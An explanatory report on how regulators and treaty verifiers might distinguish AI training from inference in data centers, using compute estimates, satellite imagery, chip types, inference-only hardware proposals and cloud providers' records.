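# Telling AI inference from AI training in data centers

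## Training, inference and what a regulator needs to know

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), with fast links that let thousands of them work on one job. Companies use these buildings for training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. It includes pre-training on large bodies of text, fine-tuning on smaller sets, and reinforcement learning. Inference is running a model with its parameters fixed to produce outputs. When those outputs go to users, engineers call it serving. Reinforcement learning involves both kinds of work because the model has to generate outputs before it can learn from their scores.

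The same GPU can be used for training or inference, so a regulator or treaty inspector (called a verifier in this field) who knows only that a data center's chips are busy can't tell which they are doing.

The distinction between training and inference matters because rules on AI computing have mostly applied to training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, attributes this focus to the fact that for some years a model's abilities came mainly from the computation used to train it. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). Some proposals go further. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites as part of its motivation a plan by Scher and colleagues for an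 international agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain sizes but would not restrict inference. Under such a rule, a developer with a prohibited training run would have a reason to describe it as inference, so enforcement would depend on being able to tell the two apart.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance, because models can now gain ability by computing for longer at inference and because fine-tuning has become more powerful. That weakens the case for writing new rules around the distinction, but any rule that already relies on it still needs a way to check which of the two a data center is doing.

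### What the chips do

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the GPUs run a large batch of tokens through the model's layers to get predictions (the forward pass). They compare the predictions with the actual text, then work back through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). Finally, they use the results, called gradients, to update the model's parameters (the optimizer update). A large run repeats this cycle with new batches for weeks or months.

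Inference needs only forward passes, which happen in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel in one pass. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a new pass for each, because every token depends on the ones before it. The GPU keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation at each pass. In pre-training, by contrast, the model already has the full text, so it can learn from every position in a sequence at once, according to an article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine.

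That contrast changes how hard the chip works. On every pass, the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can use them. When a pass covers thousands of tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching and the processor stays busy, but when it covers a single token, the processor is mostly idle. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that arithmetic starts to take longer than fetching at about 240 tokens on Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip. A training batch can hold millions of tokens, and a prompt of ordinary length easily exceeds 240. In decode, though, each user contributes one token per pass, so reaching 240 would take 240 people waiting for answers at the same moment.

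Operators therefore batch requests, decoding for many users together. Batch size is limited because each user's conversation needs its own cache and users notice delay. In the textbook's example, the 13 billion parameters of LLaMA 2-13B take up 26 GB at inference. The cache for one conversation of 8,192 tokens adds 6.7 GB, so the caches for four such conversations need more memory than the parameters. Training the same model requires about 40 GB for parameters, 100 GB for optimizer state (running statistics that the update needs) and around 2.5 TB for intermediate results saved for the backward pass, spread over many chips. Inference keeps no optimizer state or gradients.

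Training might leave a physical trace in several places. One is the backward pass, which uses electricity for computation that inference never performs. But prefill also consists of large multiplications that keep the processor busy, so on a coarse power meter, a site that mostly processes long documents could look much like one that trains models.

The optimizer update is more distinctive. It comes once per training step, after the backward pass, and involves a lot of memory traffic for relatively little arithmetic. Inference has no equivalent. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current that GPUs drew while running many different programs and found that the update made training particularly recognizable.

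Training also requires chips to synchronize. In a common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different slice of the batch. Each group finishes the backward pass with different gradients, and the groups have to combine these before the update or the copies would drift apart. A 13-billion-parameter model with gradients stored as 16-bit numbers produces 26 GB of gradients per copy at every step. Two copies of a model that serve different users don't need to exchange data. Chips that share one copy do exchange data during inference, but Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that communication time in fast serving depends mainly on the delay of each message rather than the volume of data.

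Tightly coupled chips also stop together. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 GPUs, and the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day, according to *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report on hardware that could prove how its owner uses it. A site serving thousands of independent requests can usually keep running when one machine fails.

All of this describes ordinary software with ordinary settings. It gives reasons to expect training and inference to differ, but measurements are needed to show whether the difference persists in a real data center.

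### Counting the arithmetic

The standard estimate of compute is 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for inference. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying a table of token data by a table of parameters. Suppose there are N tokens, and the parameter table has P rows and M columns, so it holds P × M parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes 2NPM operations.

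The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size. One calculates how the error depends on the parameters, so that the optimizer can change them. The other calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Each costs 2NPM, which brings the backward pass to 4NPM and the total to 6NPM, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* sets out. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same reasoning to report its training compute. With N now standing for a model's total parameters and D for the tokens it processes:

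- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × D

The formulas leave out attention, the operation that combines information across tokens, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. By the textbook's estimate, attention in a large model exceeds the rest of the computation only at around 64,000 tokens of context. Developers who are short of memory sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass, which raises the actual computation above 6 operations per parameter per token. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters that a token uses.

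DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a model of that last type, and it makes a good worked example because there are public figures for both its training and its serving. According to Petrie and Aarne it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Suppose that its training text came to 15 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. Training then took about

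6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

For the serving side, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of a statement by the company, covers 24 hours in late February 2025. V3 and R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, together took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. Of the incoming tokens, 342 billion were already in a cache and needed no fresh prefill. That leaves 434 billion tokens to compute, or

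2 × 37 billion × 434 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a day.

At that pace, serving uses as much compute as the whole training run in about 104 days. In general, training uses three times as much compute per token as inference, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in service as it did in training.

Counting chips instead of operations gives a similar picture, and needs no guess about the training text. The training run occupied 2,048 GPUs of the H800 type for 56 days, or about 115,000 GPU-days. The two models' serving occupied 1,814 H800s on average, so it got through the same number of GPU-days in about 63 days. At its busiest the service used 2,224 chips, slightly more than the training run had. (If the guess of 15 trillion tokens is about right, each GPU did roughly 60 percent as much arithmetic per day in serving as in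 training. Decode's habit of waiting on memory would explain at least part of that.)

So a verifier who knew only the total compute, or only the number of chips and how long they ran, could not tell which of the two jobs DeepSeek's machines had been doing. For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "compute accounting", which estimates how much computation a customer consumed, from "workload classification", which identifies what kind it was. Accounting alone still gives an upper limit on the size of any run at a site. If the site's total computation for a year is below a rule's threshold, then no run above the threshold took place wholly within that site that year. If the total is above the threshold, the verifier also needs to know the kind of work.

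### Three questions about one building

The question "Is this an inference data center?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that answers it in one sense may be of very little use in the others.

*What was the facility built for?* The answer depends on its design, including which chips it has, how many, and how fast the links between them are. It changes slowly, over months or years, and bears mainly on what is possible. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's hardware and how long they have it can show whether they could have completed a large training run, but not whether they did.

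What a data center is running can change within hours. DeepSeek says it uses all its machines to serve users when demand is high during the day, then reassigns some of them to research and training at night. An inspector visiting at noon would correctly find only inference but miss the training done at night.

*How much undeclared work could it be running?* The verifier starts from a declaration, the operator's own statement of the work its hardware runs, and estimates how much other work the hardware could be doing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its data center for inference and 20 percent for training, when the entire facility is working on one large training run. Both claimed uses could have looked plausible on a spot check, but the declared split is false, and the real training compute is five times the declared amount.

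This last question is by far the hardest, because a small part of a big site is still a lot of hardware. If a verifier rules out training on 95 percent of a facility's 100,000 GPUs, the remaining 5,000 are still more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A method that correctly identifies the work on every chip it monitors can still fail if it monitors too few chips or monitors them too briefly.

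Researchers treat classifying workloads and verifying developers' claims about them as separate problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions, lists workload classification under assessment and the verification of compute workloads under a separate heading for checking developers' claims. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test that learns what the permitted, declared work looks like and flags whatever departs from it.

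### Who might be concealing what

How far to trust any of this evidence depends on the operator, which here means whoever runs the hardware. The operator may be a cloud company that rents machines to others or an AI developer with its own data centers.

In the cooperative case, nobody changes their workload to mislead the verifier. Mistakes then come from the variety of real programs and from similarities between training and some kinds of inference, such as heavy prefill. Much of the evidence on telling workloads apart comes from tests under these conditions, and it is a reasonable guide for gathering statistics or checking reports that companies have no motive to falsify.

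A different problem arises when the cloud company is honest but a customer renting its GPUs disguises a training run as something else. According to Rahman and Tajdari, such a customer controls the programs on the rented machines but not the underlying operating system, the software that divides machines among customers, or the hardware. The provider can therefore rely on its own measurements without having to trust the customer. Heim and colleagues compare the likely behavior to "structuring" in banking, where someone breaks a large transaction into small ones to stay below the level at which the bank must report it. A developer could similarly spread one training run over several cloud companies so that no single provider's total would cross the threshold.

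A hardware owner who is hiding training controls the chips, their software, the job schedule and perhaps the measuring instruments too. The readings that a chip reports about itself (its telemetry) can then be trusted only as far as they are protected from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari have to assume hardware that stops the owner from switching off or falsifying those readings, and they acknowledge that software alone can't provide this protection. They also argue that physics constrains both customers and owners, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass and uses energy accordingly. That seems right, but it only limits how much training an owner can fit within a given power supply, and an owner with enough power and patience may find that limit tolerable.

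It also matters whether the owner is a company or a state. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to limit any cheating to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, although they note that dozens of people took part in the technical changes behind Volkswagen's false emissions results. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. Rival governments are also unlikely to have an honest cloud company as an intermediary, because they may not agree on anyone they would both allow to look so deeply into their AI programs. They might instead design the monitoring equipment jointly, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a government planning to cheat could then build a subtle weakness into it from the start.

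## What buildings, locations and chips show

An operator can keep inspectors out of a data center, but it can't hide a building that covers tens of football fields or the substations that power it. If the operator won't cooperate, a verifier has to start with this outside evidence. It gives a fair idea of how large the site is, but only a weak indication of what the site is for and almost none of what its chips are currently doing.

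### Reading a site from above

Commercial satellites take ordinary daylight photographs that anyone can buy, and some are free. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, uses such photographs to follow the construction of one AI data center and identify the equipment at another.

The first site is at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, the data center company Khazna announced that it had broken ground there on 20 data halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each. The analyst put images from May 2024 to November 2025 in order and compared them with the company's announcements. The claim about breaking ground held up, because an image from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed soil. A later claim did not. Khazna said on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image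 from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and builders still seem to have been laying concrete in late May. The steelwork was nearing completion only around August. (Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the analyst acknowledges.)

The Ajman images show how fast the site grew and that construction lagged behind the company's announcements. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of equipment the builders planned. None of this shows whether the halls will be used for training or inference.

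The second site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built and was already running. The analyst used a sharp image from October 2025 to label each piece of equipment by its shape. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks, backup generators are plain boxes in rows, and cooling towers have large circular fans on top. These features are visible at about 50 centimeters per pixel or better.

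The analyst first estimated size from the grid connections. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the analyst assumed it had the same capacity, which broadly matched what the utility said it would supply. The method worked well, but it needed the utility's published figure for comparison.

Permits state what an operator is allowed to install, so outsiders can check for violations. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. The October satellite image shows 12, within the 15 permanent turbines that xAI had permission for by then. Outside monitoring succeeded in this case, although the violation concerned power equipment and not the kind of computing inside.

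Cooling equipment gives another estimate of a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts a site's chillers and cooling towers and converts them into power capacity. For Colossus, this gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later put the site at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, in a statement quoted in Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other overheads. At the same rate, 200 to 500 MW could power between 147,000 and 367,000 GPUs. The difference between those two figures is more than 100 times the number of GPUs that DeepSeek used to train V3.

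Even a perfect estimate of capacity would not show how much of it the operator uses. An analyst can count cooling towers but can't see how fast the fans turn, and there may be little sign of activity outside a finished data center beyond parked cars. Thermal cameras might help. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. Heat could show that a hall is busy, but not whether it is running training or inference, because a megawatt of prefill produces as much heat as a megawatt of training.

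Analysts may also miss small sites, which can occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and may struggle to find even large ones without knowing where to look. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips at a site. The Colossus case mostly supports this, but the turbine count there and the construction record at Ajman show that analysts can still use images to check some of what a company installs and announces.

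### Whether location gives the purpose away

A common rule of thumb is that training sites are remote and densely packed with chips, while inference sites are near cities. This makes some engineering sense. Training doesn't have to respond to users in real time, so a developer can build wherever power and land are cheap, and the chips need to be close together because they exchange so much data. Inference sites near users can respond faster because data travels a shorter distance.

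The delay is small, though. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 200,000 kilometers per second, so a data center 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, and somewhat more on real routes. Generating an answer takes much longer. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so a model with 26 GB of parameters, like the LLaMA example above, takes at least 8 milliseconds per token, or about 4 seconds for a 500-token answer. Moving the data center 1,000 kilometers closer would therefore save the user about as much time as it takes to generate one token. Delay matters more for voice products, but Stratechery expects most future inference to come from AI agents working without a person waiting, and delay would hardly matter for them.

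Rack density is also a poor sign of whether a data center does training or inference. AMD is offering its 72-GPU Helios rack for prefill, a stage of inference. Backup generators don't reliably indicate inference either. Users notice an outage, while a training run can resume from its last saved state, but Colossus still had rows of generators when it was known as one of the world's largest training clusters.

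The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a fairly small city, roughly fits the rule. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, on more than 100,000 chips over what was probably four to six months. Colossus doesn't fit, because it is in Memphis, a large city. Classifying it by location would have given the wrong answer about its original use, though two sites can't disprove a general tendency.

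The rule would also be least useful when a developer is hiding a training run, which is when a verifier most needs it. Developers build remote, dense campuses when they have no reason to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that if governments prohibited large training runs, violators would spread them over many smaller sites.

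### Campuses that change jobs

Colossus is also the clearest case of a site switching from training to inference. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the computing capacity of the original site, now called Colossus 1, from SpaceX, which by then controlled it. Anthropic said it would have the capacity within the month and use it for Claude's paying subscribers. According to Stratechery, the same GPUs had earlier been used for training. The 300 MW site thus went from training one company's models to serving another's without needing any changes on its roof.

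The article adds that SpaceX kept a second site, Colossus 2, "presumably" for both training and inference. This is a guess about a private company's plans, but a reasonable one, since GPUs can do both. DeepSeek also uses the same machines for both, serving users by day and moving machines to research and training at night.

Knowing how AI developers usually divide their computing would help, but the available figures are for the industry as a whole. Deloitte, a consulting firm, put inference at a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and projected two thirds for 2026, according to Normal Computing's *ai inference needs new hardware*. Normal Computing develops hardware for inference, so it has a commercial interest in the trend. Individual developers may be far from the average. One with few users, as Stratechery describes xAI, can use much more of its compute for training.

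If the projection is right, someone who guessed "inference" for a randomly chosen unit of AI compute would be correct about two thirds of the time, so any method of telling the two apart should at least beat that rate. The growth of inference also makes a false claim to be running only inference more believable, because a huge fleet that only serves users is no longer unusual. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requirements on how developers allocate compute, so that chips taken off frontier development would be used to serve existing models or for safety research. To enforce this, a regulator would need figures from inside each developer, because an industry average can't show whether one company is complying.

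### Chips sold for inference

Since buildings reveal so little about purpose, a verifier might look at the chips the operator bought. Chips are expensive, and Fithian notes that companies create records when they make them, sell them and write them off against tax. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make chips and partly because distributed training can spread one training run across many buildings. Purchase records are good evidence of a data center's size, but they are evidence of its purpose only if the chips suit training better than inference, or the reverse, and for most of the AI boom they haven't.

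It is starting to change because decode leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Decode needs memory that can hold both the parameters and the key-value cache and deliver them quickly, but chip designers have to trade speed against size.

Cerebras, a US chip company, makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory on the chip. According to Stratechery, its WSE-3 has 44 GB of memory and reads it at 21,000 terabytes per second, while an H100 has 80 GB and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second. The WSE-3 could therefore read the 26 GB model about 6,000 times faster. But it would have only 18 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for two conversations of 8,192 tokens at 6.7 GB each, while the H100 would have room for eight. This makes Cerebras chips very attractive for fast answers but less so for large models or long conversations.

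Hardware companies have responded by dividing inference between different chips. AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, a newsletter article, describes several such arrangements from December 2025 to July 2026:

- Nvidia bought the inference business of Groq for $20 billion and now offers a rack that uses its own GPUs for prefill and Groq's chips for decode.
- AMD and Cerebras announced a joint system, with AMD's GPUs for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode.
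- Amazon's cloud business paired its Trainium chips with Cerebras systems in the same way.
- Intel demonstrated a rack with Nvidia GPUs for prefill and chips from SambaNova for decode.

An order for thousands of decode chips would be decent evidence that a site's owner planned to serve models, but it would not rule out training. In the Nvidia, AMD and Intel systems, prefill runs on GPUs that can also train models, so an operator could leave the decode chips idle and use the GPUs for a training run.

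Decode chips vary in how well they suit training. Cerebras wafers can train models, although according to Stratechery the links between them are too weak to make this appealing. Groq's chips keep parameters in a small on-chip memory, and one chip can't hold a large model. Training also needs memory for gradients, optimizer state and intermediate results, so Groq's chips look poorly suited to it, though this doesn't rule it out.

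Taalas, a Canadian company that AMD has agreed to buy, goes furthest by building a trained model's parameters permanently into the silicon. Training can't update these parameters because they are part of the wiring. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* explains that a customer who wants a different model needs different hardware. Taalas says it can adapt the design by changing two metal layers, out of roughly 100 according to AI Central, and ship cards about two months after it receives a new model, but it can't change chips that have already left the factory. However, AI Central reports that the company's first chip has memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that customize a model, so the chip can run fine-tuned versions of its one model.

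### Chips made unfit for training

Some researchers want to use this commercial trend for arms control. If a chip could run models but not train them, a verifier could count chips and worry much less about how they were used.

Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the mechanisms that need an early start. They rate the technical feasibility as medium, with one to four years of development, and warn that people could repurpose some of today's inference chips for training. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of chip designs, lists what training requires beyond inference: support for the backward pass and the optimizer update, more memory, and greater numerical accuracy. The concern about repurposing is well founded because the backward pass consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward pass, so a chip flexible enough to run many different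 models already has most of what the backward pass needs. Leaving out dedicated support for it is therefore not enough, and designers need another restriction, such as fixed parameters, low precision, scarce memory, slow links to other chips, or a lock that admits only approved models.

The most ambitious version is the "hardwired pause", which Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers proposed in a working paper in October 2026. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only inference-only chips, perhaps for ten years. Countries would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available, and people could keep using existing models. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen summarize the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They also suggest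 internationally governed "scientific preserves" in which researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work.

The plan relies on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Fithian doubts that China is close to replacing the whole supply chain at home. He and Holliday assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. They don't address the harder case, in which a country refuses to pause.

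By Holliday's standard, an inference-only chip must not be "practically useful" for training new models. This is easier to achieve than making training impossible, but the standard doesn't specify how large the handicap must be. If such a chip trained at a tenth of the speed of an ordinary one, a million of them could do the work of 100,000 ordinary chips, roughly the number that trained Astra, and a successful pause would put millions of them into service. The handicap would have to be much larger than tenfold, or the lock on approved models would have to withstand a determined state for a decade.

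Cost is another objection. Analysts told Network World that chips tied to one model suit only stable, high-volume work, because most businesses want to be able to change models. The plan's supporters have a good answer, which is that models go out of date quickly because developers keep training new ones, and a pause would stop that. They concede that a pause could also turn the developers of the approved models into privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

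Inference-only hardware may still be dangerous, because extra computation at inference can partly substitute for training, as *Beyond Training* argues. *The Closing Window* (2026), which proposes monitoring data centers and tracking chip production, would allow inference on today's systems on the grounds that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If developers created catastrophically dangerous systems, it would require monitoring inference too, including in small clusters.

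### The chips already installed

Even if every new chip were unfit for training, existing chips could still be used for it. Colossus 1 alone has more than twice as many chips as Fithian's minimum for training Astra. A pause would have to begin with a count of existing chips, and according to the plan, the pause might not last if that count were incomplete.

Fithian argues that the scale of frontier training makes cheating hard, because an evader would need to divert 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. This is persuasive for a run that takes months, but a ten-year pause gives an evader time to go slowly. By his figures, training Astra took roughly 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months. A hidden fleet of 10,000 similar chips could do the same amount of work in about three and a half to five years if it ran as efficiently. That would only reproduce a model from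 before the pause, and going well beyond it would take far more computation. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, and Mint acknowledges that they would also make defection easier to hide.

Growth in the stock of chips matters for the same reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China, points out that if compute keeps growing while both sides comply, a side that later restarts in secret will reach the frozen frontier sooner. The hardwired pause would largely avoid this problem if the added chips really were bad at training, but an agreement that let countries keep buying ordinary GPUs for inference would not.

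Proposals differ on how small a cluster to count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an agreement, proposed by researchers at the institute, that would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size could fit in a few server cabinets, far too small to find in satellite images, so the register would depend on sales records and inspections. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that buys $10 million of computers wants to claim the deduction. That is a sensible expectation for companies, but tax records wouldn't reveal chips that a government is hiding, because it has no deduction to claim.

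## What cloud providers' records show

Chip registers and tax records show, at best, who owns a chip. If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the company's records can show much more, because it needs to know who used which machines, and for how long, to bill them. Heim and colleagues propose using these records to enforce rules on AI. Cloud providers would act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks do when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A provider would keep records on its largest customers, check what they say they are running, and cut off their access if they broke the rules.

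### What providers already hold

Billing data, which cover the type and number of chips and the hours of use, are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the provider assigns the machines itself. Providers also record power draw and traffic between machines for maintenance, and they meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. Some also record how busy each chip's processor and memory are, although this is difficult when a customer rents bare machines and controls all the software on them. A customer could change these readings by running a job differently, but Heim and colleagues expect that to make the job slower or more expensive. Providers don't normally look at a customer's code, data or model.

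A provider can convert the chip-hours on a bill into an estimate of compute, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 40,000 of them running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) could perform at most

40,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Chips run well below their top speed on real jobs. If they run at 34 percent of that speed, as Heim and colleagues assume, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. Heim and colleagues say that reaching the threshold in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s, which seems too many on these assumptions. A provider that measures how busy the chips were can use the measured figure instead of the assumed 34 percent.

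Identifying the type of job requires more of the record. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to combine tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant processor use, a regular pattern of traffic between machines, and little traffic with the internet. Processor use usually varies during inference. A provider could set a limit for each feature by hand or fit a statistical classifier to labelled examples. It would also ask the customer to declare the job's purpose, and would investigate if the record didn't match.

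### Two customers with the same bill

Suppose two customers each use 86.4 million GPU-hours over 90 days. Their records, invented for this example, might look like this:

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 40,000 throughout | 20,000 at night, 60,000 in the evening, 40,000 on average |
| Rental | One block, reserved for 90 days | Mostly by the hour |
| Location | One cluster with fast links throughout | Eight regions, with fast links inside small groups |
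| Processor use | Steady, with a few short stops | Rises and falls during the day |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular | Light between groups |
| Traffic with the internet | Very little after the first upload | Constant, rising and falling with processor use |

The two customers have the same GPU-hours, so they have the same upper limit on compute. The other entries suggest that A is training a model and B is serving one. B's daily rhythm is good evidence of serving, because users sleep and there is no benefit to slowing a training run at night. The matching internet traffic strengthens that evidence. The evidence that A is training is weaker because several legitimate jobs produce a similar record.

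One is batch inference, in which a company runs a model over a large collection of material with no user waiting. It might summarize millions of archived documents or generate text for training another model. The chips can work at full speed day and night, and the results may never leave the cluster. Such a customer would match A in almost every row, except that traffic between machines would be lighter because separate copies of a model don't have to combine gradients. A weather simulation might match A in that traffic too, since its machines also exchange data regularly. Heim and colleagues expect counters on the chips to distinguish most scientific work from AI, which tends to use less precise numbers, but they note that providers rarely collect such detailed readings on individual customers.

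A long reservation of linked chips has also become a weaker sign of training. A provider that relied on A's first three rows would label Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 as training, even though Anthropic said it would use the chips to serve subscribers.

A cloud provider could misclassify a customer that serves users by day and trains on the spare machines at night, as DeepSeek does with its own machines. The customer's total load would seem level around the clock, and the record would fit neither inference nor training. The provider would have to look at each job separately.

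### How well this works on real jobs

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 GPU jobs from a computing cluster at MIT. The classifiers identified which of ten model designs a job used, so the figure doesn't show how often a provider would confuse training with inference. Heim and colleagues add that in studies like this one, the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and probably with more uniform software than real customers use.

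They also warn that a 5 percent error rate may be far too high in practice. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, and 10 of them are training runs customers should have reported. If the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of the other jobs, it raises about 50 false alarms. Even if it catches all 10 training runs, about five out of six flags are wrong, and each false alarm could put an innocent customer under investigation.

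More recent work by Rahman and Tajdari addresses the question more directly by testing whether a classifier can recognize training, but it used 1,404 of their own runs on machines with at most eight GPUs, not real customers' workloads. The classifier's accuracy belongs with the evidence from single GPUs. They also cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. That study used a real provider's fleet, but it was for energy planning, not for checking what customers had declared.

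Cloud providers may be better at telling inference from training than the published research suggests. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect the relevant data to understand customers' workloads and improve their service. But a regulator would need error rates measured on paying customers' jobs, and neither the interviews nor the researchers' own test runs provide them.

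### One run, several providers

If a developer divides a training run among several clouds, each provider sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make this impractical. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it. Few companies have that much capacity to rent out. But the argument holds only if the threshold falls as research reduces the compute that models need. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes ten times the threshold today would take only slightly more than the threshold in two years.

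Their own solution is to add the parts back together. Each provider compares every job with three limits: total compute, compute per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as "potentially training". If the law applies from 10^26 FLOP, they suggest setting the limit on total compute at 10^24, so that small parts of a large run still count. The method then combines each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran simultaneously and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

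This method should be hard to evade because a developer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training requires. Training slowly wouldn't help the developer much either, because Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit low enough that a frontier training run below it would take at least three or four years. They argue that the model would be out of date by then.

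These limits would also flag a lot of inference. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years gives about 10^18 per second, which 1,000 H100s can reach at full speed, so any customer with more chips than that would be flagged whatever it was doing. DeepSeek's service, at 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, would pass the 10^24 limit in about a month. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they would rather inspect a few innocent customers than miss a training run, and they expect few customers to be large enough to need inspecting. The false alarms were easier to accept when few companies served models on this scale. "Potentially training" now means little more than "large", which helps an inspector decide whom to inspect but not determine which customers are training.

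Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole defense depends on each provider classifying its own jobs reliably, while Seferis and Fist say that rough classification is enough. Both can be right, because rough limits are enough to catch large customers, but clearing those that only run inference takes a reliable classifier.

The method also makes demands on every provider:

- Fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and all of them take part.
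- Each one records the necessary measurements for every job.
- Each one knows who its customers really are.
- They share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator.

The third and fourth assumptions are the weakest. Jobs are added up by customer, so a developer that rents under several names would look like several smaller customers. Providers can ask for documents and investigate who ultimately owns a company, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of what they submit. Sharing is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist consider this mainly a political problem, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. The first assumption is also weak, because few companies can host a whole frontier run but many more could host a hundredth of one. A comment from the AI policy research group GovAI, *Accessing Controlled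 AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, therefore recommends watching cloud use below the reporting threshold too.

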